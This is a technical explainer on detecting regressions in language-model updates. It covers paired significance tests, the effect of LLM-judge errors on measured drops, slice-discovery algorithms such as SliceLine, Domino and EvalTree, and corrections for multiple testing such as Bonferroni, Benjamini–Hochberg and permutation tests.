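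Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, although the rate was lower in their simulations. An operator who wants to guarantee at most 5% can lower each threshold to 1.67%. The w8a16 model would still be flagged, but the 0.29-point fall in the 70B model would not. That fall would be flagged at the 5% level only if the operator had chosen the pooled or max-drop test in advance.

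Running each prompt several times reduces the noise further, but the repeats are not independent. If a model gave identical answers every time, counting ten repeats as separate prompts would multiply b and c by ten and make the p-value far too small. Kübler and colleagues instead average the scores for each prompt. They then swap the two versions' averages at random, prompt by prompt, and count how often this produces a fall at least as large as the observed one. This also works for graded scores. On a question-answering test, it gave a p-value of 0.14% for one compressed model, while turning the scores into passes and failures gave 4.7%.

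### How judge errors shrink a drop

The calculations so far assume that every score is correct. A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it passes a good response, and its specificity is the probability that it fails a bad one. If the true success rate is θ, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the rate that the judge reports as

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity).

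The last term is the same before and after a change if the judge's accuracy stays the same, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

observed drop = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true drop.

If the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, the multiplier is 0.7, and the affected slice's pass rate appears to fall from 83% to 69%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20. The power of a single unpaired test on the slice falls from about 99% to 81%. A judge that passes good and bad responses equally often has a multiplier of zero and cannot detect any regression. A judge whose verdicts vary from run to run also causes extra flips, which add noise to a paired test.

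*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then reverses the formula to estimate the true success rate. This corrects the size of the drop but does not restore the lost statistical power, because dividing by 0.7 enlarges the noise as well as the signal.

### Judges whose accuracy varies

If the judge's accuracy differs between versions, its errors no longer cancel. Suppose a new version is as good as the old one but writes in a style that lowers the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If both versions have a true success rate of 90%, the new version will score 9 points lower. A difference in accuracy can also hide a real drop. The 20-point drop in the running example would not appear in the judge's scores if specificity fell from 80% to 33%, perhaps because the new version's wrong answers sound more convincing.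 Pairing doesn't solve either problem, because it cancels the difficulty of the prompts but not the judge's errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that judges can reverse the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Applying one shared correction to both models made the estimates worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. In maths the models were practically tied, yet the judges reported gaps of 4.6 and 3.8 points. Two versions of the same model may differ less than these two models in how hard they are to grade, but an operator cannot assume so without checking.

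A judge's accuracy can also differ between slices. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages and gave it a reliability score of 0.71 in Hindi but 0.55 in Swahili. In Swahili, swapping the order of the two responses left its verdict unchanged only 48% of the time. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites Fu and Liu's study of five judges in 25 languages, which found low agreement overall and even lower agreement in languages with little training data. A weak judge would make a regression in one of these languages look smaller than an equal regression in English.

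In *M-GATE* (2026), a panel of three judges agreed with people about equally well whether a language had much or little training data. The panel scored about 0.3 points lower than people in the better-resourced languages and matched them in the least-resourced ones. A constant difference like this distorts comparisons between languages but cancels when the same judges compare two versions within one language. Figures pooled across languages can hide such differences, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that did not report reliability separately for each language. Agreement also depends on the quality being scored. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly well on refusals to violent requests but poorly on cultural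 sensitivity.

The judge can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of judge versions on student essays and found that severity shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of judges scored the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, though its written comments still differed between proposals.

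Scoring both versions' responses with the same judge, instead of reusing old scores, prevents a judge update from looking like a regression. For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the current judge to regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled responses. Because these responses never change, a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. The method detected a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs. But a fixed set of old responses cannot show whether an unchanged judge grades the new version less accurately. To check this, the operator needs human labels on responses from both versions, including some from the slices where the judge is likely to be weakest.

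## Dividing prompts into slices when the categories are not known

A paired comparison shows which prompts flipped, but a localised regression stands out only if the affected prompts are in the same group. Slice discovery is the search for such groups when nobody has labelled them. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers and tabular data, to find inputs on which a single model makes many errors. With some changes, the same methods can be used to look for regressions. Each produces candidate slices, which seldom match the affected group exactly.

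### The cost of a poor match

The precision of a candidate is the fraction of its requests that belong to the affected group. Its recall is the fraction of the affected group that it contains.

Suppose the affected group has n requests in each window and a drop d, and nothing else changes. The candidate then has n × recall / precision requests, and its success rate falls by precision × d. With v again standing for the variance of a single score, the candidate's signal-to-noise ratio is

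precision × d × √( n × recall / (precision × 2v) ) = √(precision × recall) × d × √(n / 2v).

The part after the first square root is the ratio for the affected group itself, so a poor match multiplies this ratio by √(precision × recall). The average over all requests has a recall of 100% and a precision of s, which gives the factor √s again.

In the running example, the match affects the signal as follows:

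| Candidate slice | Precision | Recall | Requests in each window | Expected drop | Signal-to-noise ratio | Power of a single test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affected slice | 100% | 100% | 100 | 20 points | 4.7 | 99% |
| Affected slice plus one healthy slice | 50% | 100% | 200 | 10 points | 3.3 | 93% |
| Half the affected slice plus 50 other requests | 50% | 50% | 100 | 10 points | 2.4 | 73% |
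| A quarter of the affected slice | 100% | 25% | 25 | 20 points | 2.4 | 71% |
| Affected slice plus nine healthy slices | 10% | 100% | 1,000 | 2 points | 1.5 | 44% |

A slice that is too coarse has low precision, and one that is too fine has low recall. Halving precision reduces the signal as much as halving recall does.

Using nested slices of several sizes reduces the risk of choosing the wrong size. Suppose the groups at each level of a hierarchy are twice as large as those at the level below. If the affected group contains a group from one level and lies inside a group from the next level up, the better of those two groups keeps at least 84% of the signal from testing exactly the affected group. A tree that splits every group in two has fewer than twice as many groups in total as at its finest level, so testing every level at most doubles the number of tests.

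Nesting doesn't help if the hierarchy sorts prompts by the wrong property. Suppose the affected group is 100 Swahili prompts, spread evenly over 20 topics of 5,000 requests each. Each topic has a recall of 5% and a precision of 0.1%, and keeps less than 1% of the signal. Overlapping slices avoid this because the same prompt can count under its language, its topic and the server that handled it, but they also create more candidates to test.

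### Combinations of recorded properties

The simplest candidate slices are combinations of properties that the logs already record. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder to search these combinations. Its input is a table of each example's properties and the model's loss on that example, a number that is higher for worse predictions. The program turns numerical properties into ranges, then tries every slice defined by a single property, such as "country = Germany".

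For each slice, the program takes the difference between the average loss inside and outside the slice and divides it by the typical spread of losses. If this "effect size" is large enough, the program tests whether chance could explain the difference. It reports slices that pass and adds a second property to those that don't, then a third, until it has found as many slices as the user wants. The output is a short list of readable descriptions, with the simplest and largest slices first.

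To test the search, Chung and colleagues corrupted half the labels in randomly chosen slices. Slice Finder recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which divides the data into pieces that cannot overlap. Clustering similar examples did much worse. However, the planted slices were combinations of the properties that Slice Finder searches, which gave it an advantage over clustering.

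Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give a way to skip most combinations and still guarantee the highest-scoring slices. They score each slice as

α × (average error in the slice / average error overall − 1) − (1 − α) × (total examples / examples in the slice − 1),

where α sets the importance of error relative to size. Adding a property to a slice can only remove examples, so the new slice cannot have more examples or more total error than any of the slices it came from. This gives an upper limit on its score. SliceLine discards a combination, and everything below it, when the combination must be too small or its limit is no higher than the scores already found.

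In an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and 76 million distinct property values, only 209 values were common enough to meet the minimum slice size. These could form more than 21,000 pairs, but SliceLine had to evaluate only 1,209 of them. It searched combinations of up to six properties in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers.

The savings depend heavily on ignoring small slices. By default, SliceLine requires a slice to contain at least 1% of the data, or 1,000 requests in the running example, so it would never test the affected slice. Lowering the minimum would not be enough, because SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores. At α = 0.95, the setting Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most experiments, the affected slice gains about 2 points for having three times the average error but loses 50 for being small.

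*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) searches more selectively. It first tests slices defined by one property, then adds further properties to those with the lowest p-values. On a census dataset, it tested 30,308 candidates and found 374 slices with significantly poor performance, while an exhaustive search tested 63,861 and found 303. The counts differ partly because the tests use random resampling. The selective search took about an eighth of the computing time. But each test used a 1% threshold with no correction for the number of tests, so chance alone could produce hundreds of findings in a search of this size.

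A selective search can also miss regressions defined by two properties together. Anthropic's routing error affected short requests on long-context servers. If such requests make up only 1% of all short requests, the slice of all short requests keeps at most a tenth of the signal, and the search may never get to it.

### Clusters of similar prompts

Clustering can group prompts that have no recorded properties. It starts from an embedding of each prompt, a list of numbers that represents a text or image so that similar items lie close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then chooses k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps. The resulting groups have no names, and their quality depends on k and on which items the embedding places close together.

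Ordinary clustering ignores the model's errors. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, instead search the embedding for a region where the average loss is high. They give each item i the weight

max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

and adjust the centre and the width, set by τ, to maximise the weighted average loss. A minimum total weight keeps the region from shrinking to a few bad examples. The search starts with the whole dataset and gradually narrows. To find a second region, it reduces the losses of items in the first and starts again.

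In a set of 20,000 Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English sentences had consistently classified as negative. Nobody had labelled the reviews by language. Sorting the reviews by loss would not have found this group, because almost all the reviews with the highest losses had the wrong sentiment label.

d'Eon and colleagues tried regions from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They could see no common theme in the smallest, and settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. The affected slice in the running example makes up 0.1%. A group of 5,000 requests that contained all of it would have a precision of 2% and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7.

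Domino fits several slices at once. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start from an embedding that places images and text in the same space. They then fit an "error-aware mixture model", which assumes that each example belongs to one of k hidden slices. Each slice has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of model predictions. An example's likelihood is

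Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embedding | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ.

The algorithm alternates between estimating which slice each example belongs to and updating the slices to fit their members. Raising γ makes it group examples more by their kind of error and less by how alike they look. To name a slice, Domino takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

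Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When errors came from a misleading correlation, such as between birds and sky, simply sorting images by their correct and predicted classes worked better than Domino's mixture model.

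### Slices described in words

A language model can sort prompts by meaning even when they share no keywords. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a program to which the user gives a set of texts and a criterion, such as "related to Muslims". SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, adds a few labelled examples and has a language model answer the question for every text. The resulting slice has a readable definition. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

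Few people slice data this way. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations and found 17 kinds of slicing criteria. Sixteen used existing labels or simple programs that measured length or searched for patterns, and only topic required machine learning.

SemSlicer works only if someone suspects the right group, and the labeller must be very accurate when that group is rare. Suppose the labeller recognises 90% of the affected prompts in the running example and wrongly includes 1% of the rest. The slice would contain 90 affected prompts and 999 others, a precision of 8%, and its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 4.7 to 1.3. If the labeller wrongly included only 0.1% of the rest, the ratio would be 3.1.

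To produce candidates without a criterion from the user, a program can have the language model describe every prompt first. EvalTree, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each prompt requires, without mentioning the prompt's specific content.
2. An embedding model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers.
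3. The program splits the prompts with k-means, then splits each cluster again, choosing the number of clusters that gives the clearest separation.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups below it.

The program then calculates the success rate at every node and tests whether it is below a threshold. It reports a weak node only if all its sufficiently large children are weak too; otherwise it looks further down the tree for a more specific weakness. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse shapes.

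A tree of skills may be poorly suited to finding a regression. Its descriptions leave out specific content, so a fault in prompts about one country's tax rules could be scattered across reading, arithmetic and writing. Requiring every large child to be weak also reduces statistical power, since each child has less data than its parent. For detection, it is better to test each node on its own and use the children only to describe what the test found.

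*HiBug2* (2025) lists slices defined by one descriptive attribute, then by combinations of two and three, and drops those with too few examples. These slices can overlap, unlike the branches of a tree.

### Clusters of real conversations

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models without having staff read their chats. A language model first extracts "facets" of each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task. The system embeds one of these facets, groups the conversations with k-means, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at the "writing assistance" cluster and move down to one for help with writing a dark comedy. The analyst can also colour or sort clusters by other facets, such as language or number of turns.

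The system is meant to describe usage, but an operator could score its clusters and compare the scores between periods. This would suit companies such as Anthropic, whose privacy rules limit which conversations engineers can read.

The privacy protections remove some of the groups an operator would want to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, explains that the system deletes clusters with few conversations or users, such as those with under 50 chats. The affected slice in the running example has 100 requests per window, so it would be kept as one cluster but deleted if k-means split it into three equal parts. An operator can keep the scores from small clusters by merging those clusters upwards in the hierarchy, with the usual loss of precision.

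### Searching for a change in error

Most of these methods look for groups where the model does badly, but a group can have a high error rate just because it is hard, as the maths problems were for both versions of Llama. Chung and colleagues point out that two models can be treated as one whose loss is the new model's loss minus the old model's. With scores of 0 and 1, each bad flip adds 1 to a slice's total and each good flip subtracts 1, so the total is b − c.

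This substitution requires a paired comparison. With live traffic, the operator must instead sort both periods into slices by the same rule and subtract one success rate from the other within each slice. Clustering each period separately would produce two sets of groups with no reliable way to match them.

The Spotlight can use the new values unchanged because it maximises a weighted average, which works equally well with negative numbers. EvalTree needs only a different test at each node. Counting flips instead of prompts and testing whether good flips make up less than half gives the one-sided McNemar test. Domino's mixture model needs a replacement for its labels and predictions. One option is to give each slice its own mix of bad flips, good flips and unchanged scores.

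SliceLine needs more changes, because its pruning assumes that errors are never negative. A slice with 20 bad and 20 good flips has a total of zero, but a smaller slice inside it could contain all 20 bad ones. The search would discard the larger slice and never reach the smaller one. Counting only the bad flips when calculating the upper limit fixes this, since a slice can't contain more bad flips than the larger slice it came from.

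The score also divides by the overall average, which is now the average change. In the running example, that change is only 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.055 in a paired replay. The measured average would therefore have the wrong sign about 36% of the time, and when it did, slices that got worse would look better. Ranking slices by the max-drop test's measure, (b − c) / √(b + c), avoids the division.

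### Grouping before or after scoring

Which tests are valid depends on whether the method uses the scores to form its groups. Ordinary k-means, EvalTree's tree and a fixed list of metadata combinations use only the prompts and their properties. If neither version is better, a flip within any of these groups is equally likely to go either way, so the McNemar test on any one group is valid and the operator has to correct only for the number of groups. A selective search, such as AutoSlicer's, uses the scores to choose which slices to test, so the correction has to cover every slice that it could have tested.

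The Spotlight, Domino and decision trees use the scores to choose the groups, so testing those groups on the same data would raise false alarms far too often. Suppose 100,000 prompts have 3,000 flips and nothing has changed, so about half the flips are bad. Suppose also that a method arranges the prompts in a line by similarity and may pick any stretch of it. The longest unbroken run of bad flips will typically be about ten. If that run were tested as a slice chosen in advance, its p-value would be about 0.1%. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which give a method far more ways to draw a boundary around chance failures.

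People can introduce the same problem. For example, an engineer might read the bad flips, notice that several mention invoices, and have a language model label all prompts about invoices. The engineer has then used the scores to choose the slice, even though the language model had no access to the scores. Both kinds of search are still useful if the operator tests the resulting slices on a holdout, which is data not used in the search.

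Slices also need to depend on the model's input, not its output. Suppose a fault makes failed answers unusually short. A slice of "short answers" would then fill with failures after the change and appear to get worse, even if the fault affected all types of prompts equally. Clio's clusters carry some of this risk because its facets come from whole conversations, including the responses.

### How well people and algorithms identify slices

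*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), an early human evaluation, showed that a convincing slice can still lead to the wrong conclusion. It tested a model that recognised objects in photographs. Fifteen computer science students were given 60 groups of images: 20 from Domino, 20 from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, and 20 made up of random errors. The students wrote 180 hypotheses about where the model failed, such as "broccoli on pizza".

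The researchers then collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on its images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the object in general. 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

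How well a description fitted the images was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice from either algorithm matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group and leave out similar images that the model handles well. All three students who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions in only a quarter of cases.

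Newer algorithms recover known slices more accurately. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. They call a slice compact if its members have many links to each other. Because this follows chains of neighbours, it can recognise a group with a stretched or curved shape that has no useful centre. Their algorithm gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

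Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × linkᵢⱼ,

with a limit on the total weight. The first sum favours errors and the second favours compact groups.

On the rare slices in Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, an average of 61% of the new method's ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the known slice, compared with 53% for Domino, 29% for the Spotlight and 18% for PlaneSpot. The new method can use a change in loss directly, but the operator has to choose the slice size in advance.

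*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) clusters only the examples that the model got wrong. It uses concept bottleneck models, which predict recognisable features, such as a bird's size, and choose a class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE selects the features that most influenced the wrong answers, clusters the errors by those features' predicted values, and names each cluster after the features that define it. On four image datasets, with one way of training the models, 83% to 100% of the ten highest-ranked examples came from the matching known slice. Domino scored 41% to 86% on the same models.

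CB-SLICE doesn't apply directly to ordinary language models because they don't make their decisions through a layer of named features. Clustering only the failures is easier to adopt. In a paired replay of the running example, the affected slice makes up 0.1% of the prompts but about 1.4% of the bad flips. An operator who clusters the bad flips also has to count the good flips and unchanged prompts, since a cluster may be large only because its topic is popular or its scores are unstable.

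These high precision figures overstate how useful the slices would be for detecting regressions. If a method returned only ten of the 100 prompts in the affected slice, its precision would be perfect, but its recall would be 10% and it would keep less than a third of the signal. Konforti and colleagues also report how much of each whole discovered slice belongs to the known group, which is also precision. They prefer small, uniform slices because these make the causes of errors easier to diagnose. Yu and colleagues report average precision, which is also higher when a method finds more of the group. On rare slices, it was 52% for their method and 38% for Domino.

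For language models, Zeng and colleagues planted weaknesses by generating artificial scores that were lower on prompts requiring certain skills. They measured how much the prompts testing the planted weaknesses overlapped with those testing the weaknesses each method reported. EvalTree identified weaknesses more precisely and completely than two other language-model methods, both on maths problems and on real chat requests.

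All these tests planted or identified weaknesses in a single model, but the design also works for regressions. An operator can run the same version twice, change 20 of the second run's results from success to failure among 100 prompts of a known type, and check whether the method returns a slice that matches those prompts. Repeating this with other types of prompts and smaller drops would show which regressions the method is likely to miss.

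## Limiting false alarms when many slices are tested

Once an operator has a list of candidate slices, the simplest approach is to test each one. In the running example, this would produce about 50 false alarms, making the one true alarm hard to identify. Testing an unchanged model would produce about as many alarms. Corrections for multiple tests reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence to flag a slice.

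### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) defines the false discovery rate (FDR) as the expected fraction of reported slices that are false alarms. The fraction counts as zero when no slices are reported.

The family-wise error rate suits an automatic rollback, because one false alarm is enough to withdraw a good version. The false discovery rate (FDR) is better for a list that engineers will review, because one false lead among twenty wastes little of their time and a stricter rule would miss real regressions. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend FDR for similar cases in medicine, such as comparing two treatments in many groups of patients or screening chemicals for possible drugs.

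If nothing has changed, every reported slice is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate (FDR) equals the chance of any false alarm. An FDR limit of 5% therefore also keeps the chance of rolling back an unchanged model at or below 5%. The limit protects less well if the system acts on each slice separately, for example by sending only the requests in flagged slices back to the old version, because real regressions in some slices allow more false alarms in others. The limit also applies only to the average over many lists of reported slices, so a particular list can contain a much larger fraction of false alarms.

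### Four procedures for a fixed list

Each of these procedures starts with m p-values, one per slice. The first two limit the family-wise error rate to α, and the last two limit FDR to q.

- Bonferroni flags every slice with a p-value of at most α/m.
- Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large and flags the slices before it.
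- Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × q/m. It flags the k slices with the smallest p-values, even if some of them missed their own cut-offs.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli, from Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, is the same as BH but divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

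Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201, and the fourth was for the difference in deaths. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, so only the first three differences count as significant. BH compares the fourth p-value with 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133, so the difference in deaths counts as significant too.

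In the running example, Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. A slice must fall by about 3.9 standard errors, or 16.5 points, to reach it. The table compares the procedures when one slice drops by 20 points and when ten do, with both limits set at 5%.

| Procedure | Cut-off for the smallest p-value | In standard errors | Power with one affected slice | Average power with ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
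| No correction | 0.05 | 1.64 | 99% | 99% |
| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 74% | 74% |
| Holm | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 74% | 74% |
| BH | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 74% | 86% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.0000067 | 4.35 | 61% | 74% |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has almost no advantage over Bonferroni when only one slice is affected, because both apply the same cut-off to the smallest p-value. When ten slices are affected, each one found relaxes the cut-off for the others. After nine findings, a p-value of 0.0005 is low enough for the tenth, which corresponds to a fall of about 14 points.

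This works only if the drops are large enough for some slices to pass in the first place. If ten slices dropped by 10 points each, Bonferroni would find about one of them on average, and BH hardly more. (Higher criticism, covered in the section on rare and weak effects, looks for evidence spread over many such slices.)

BH removes fewer findings when many of the comparisons involve real changes. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared heavily compressed small language models with their original versions on tests of rare words. Of 127 differences that were significant when tested individually, 95 remained significant after BH at 5%.

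Holm never does worse than Bonferroni, but its advantage is tiny when nearly all the slices are healthy. After nine findings in the running example, its cut-off has only risen from 0.05/1,000 to 0.05/991. The gain can be substantial on a short list of tests. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm detects both 57% of the time.

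Power falls slowly as more tests are added. With a million slices of the same size instead of 1,000, the Bonferroni cut-off would rise from 3.9 to 5.3 standard errors, and the power to detect the affected slice would fall from 74% to about 32%. Power is more sensitive to traffic, and doubling the requests in each of the original 1,000 slices would raise it to about 98%.

### Testing only slices with enough flips

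A paired replay lets the operator shorten the list of slices before testing. If neither version is better, the number of flips in a slice gives no information about their direction. The operator can therefore count the flips first and test only the slices with enough of them.

With 1,000 tests, an exact McNemar test needs at least 15 flips to reach the Bonferroni cut-off, even if all of them are bad. At the 3% flip rate assumed earlier, a healthy slice of 100 prompts has about three flips, and the affected slice has about 23. Only about three of the 999 healthy slices would have nine or more flips. An operator who tests only slices with at least nine flips therefore corrects for about four tests instead of 1,000.

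This raises the power to detect a 20-point drop from about 70% to 99%, and a 10-point drop from about 5% to 65%. The gain is smaller if the normal flip rate varies a lot between slices, because unstable slices will always be on the list.

### Overlapping slices

A list that includes languages, topics and servers counts the same prompt several times. One unlucky failure can then push several slices towards an alarm. If two slices of n₁ and n₂ requests share n₁₂ of them, the correlation between their measured falls is about

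n₁₂ / √(n₁ × n₂).

The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however much the slices overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are related.

BH's original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to one-sided tests whose statistics are approximately normal and have no negative correlations. Tests for a fall between two periods normally meet this condition, because their statistics are positively correlated when slices overlap and nearly uncorrelated when they don't.

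The condition can fail if the operator instead compares each slice with all other requests. An excess of failures in one slice then makes the others look better by comparison, so the results for separate slices are negatively correlated. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure holds under any kind of dependence, but for 1,000 tests it divides the significance thresholds by about 7.5. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that, when nothing has changed, dependence that requires the full correction is rare in practice.

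Even when BH's guarantee holds, overlap can make its list of findings misleading. Suppose a regression in Swahili shows up clearly in nine overlapping slices, such as short Swahili prompts and Swahili prompts about health. BH's cut-off for a tenth slice is then 0.0005. Among about 990 healthy slices tested, at least one will pass that cut-off about 40% of the time. If one does, the engineers would see nine correct findings and one false one, which is an acceptable FDR. But the nine correct findings all come from the same regression, so one of the two apparent regressions to investigate would be false.

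### A permutation test on the largest fall

If many slices overlap, Bonferroni corrects for more tests than there really are. A permutation test measures how much chance variation the whole list produces:

1. Calculate each slice's fall in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the "before" and "after" labels across the requests, but keep every request's score and slices the same. In a paired comparison, swap the two versions' scores at random, prompt by prompt.
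3. Recalculate every slice and record the largest fall.
4. Repeat the shuffle, say 1,000 times. Flag each slice whose real fall exceeds the largest fall in at least 95% of the shuffles.

Each shuffle applies to all the slices at once, so two nearly identical slices will have nearly identical falls in every shuffle, and including both hardly changes the largest fall. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) gives the extreme case, in which m tests form B blocks of identical tests. Bonferroni uses a cut-off of α/m, but α/B would be enough, and the permutation test's cut-off is close to α/B.

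Suppose the operator in the running example adds nine near-copies of every slice, making 10,000 in total. Bonferroni's cut-off rises to 4.4 standard errors, which lowers the power to detect a given copy of the affected slice from 74% to about 59%. The permutation test's cut-off stays near 3.9. With the original 1,000 separate slices, the two methods perform about equally well.

In simulations with 100 to 10,000 tests, Meinshausen and colleagues found that the permutation test had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's procedure. The gains were largest with many highly correlated tests. They also proved that, if few effects are real and the tests form many small independent blocks, no other single-cut-off method with the same family-wise error rate can do noticeably better as the number of tests grows.

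The test only repeats calculations on stored scores, so it needs no new responses. Using the largest fall also keeps the number of shuffles manageable, because a separate permutation test for each slice would need about 20,000 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as 0.00005.

The shuffles have to preserve any dependence between requests. If one customer sends thousands of similar requests, the operator should shuffle that customer's requests as a block, since shuffling them individually would make the chance variation look too small. A change in the mix of prompts between the two periods can also cause false alarms, so paired comparisons are preferable where possible.

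Shuffling simulates a model that has not changed at all. Once one slice has regressed, the false-alarm guarantee holds for the other slices only if the chance variation among healthy slices is the same as it would be with no change. This is usually true in a before-and-after comparison, because healthy slices contain none of the affected requests. A slice that contained some would itself have got worse, unless improvements elsewhere in it cancelled the drop.

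### Testing large groups first

Testing can also follow a hierarchy. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes a procedure that tests large groups first, then tests smaller groups only within those that gave a significant result. It cites a 2008 proof by Meinshausen that this procedure controls the family-wise error rate.

One way to set the cut-offs is to give each group a share of the 5% proportional to the number of basic slices it contains. The cut-offs at each level then add up to 5%. The levels don't have to split the 5% between them, because a false alarm inside a healthy group can happen only if the group itself has already passed its cut-off. The largest healthy groups don't overlap, so their cut-offs add up to at most 5%.

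This method works well for broad regressions. Suppose the operator arranges the 1,000 slices into 100 groups of ten, and all ten slices in one group drop by 5 points. The test on that group has about a 65% chance of detecting the drop, while separate tests on the 1,000 slices have only about a 7% chance of detecting it in at least one of the ten.

The procedure works badly for the regression in the running example. The affected slice lowers its group's success rate by only 2 points, so the group passes its test less than 4% of the time, and the procedure usually stops before it reaches the slice. Starting with the average over all requests would make this worse.

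Always testing both the groups and the slices avoids the problem. If the operator splits the 5% evenly between the two levels, the power is about 59% for the broad regression and 70% for the narrow one.

FDR procedures can use hierarchies too. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (2016) also tests a group only if its parent passed. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017) defines a separate FDR for each level. This is useful if one team reads a report on languages and another a report on topics within each language, because a low rate for the two reports together could hide a high rate in one of them.

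### Weights for harm or traffic

A regression in medical advice may matter more than one in limericks, so the operator can give each slice a weight w and flag the slice if its p-value is at most w × α/m. *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* explains that both family-wise and FDR guarantees still hold if the weights average one. The operator has to choose the weights without looking at the scores under test.

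Suppose the operator gives ten high-risk slices a weight of 50 each, which leaves the other 990 with a weight of about 0.5 each. The power to detect a 20-point drop rises from 74% to 93% in a high-risk slice and falls to 70% in any other. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) likewise notes that good weights can raise power substantially, while uninformative ones usually reduce it only slightly.

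Weighting slices by traffic favours large slices twice, because they already have smaller standard errors. A rare language would have both less data and a stricter cut-off. Weights based on the harm per bad response avoid this.

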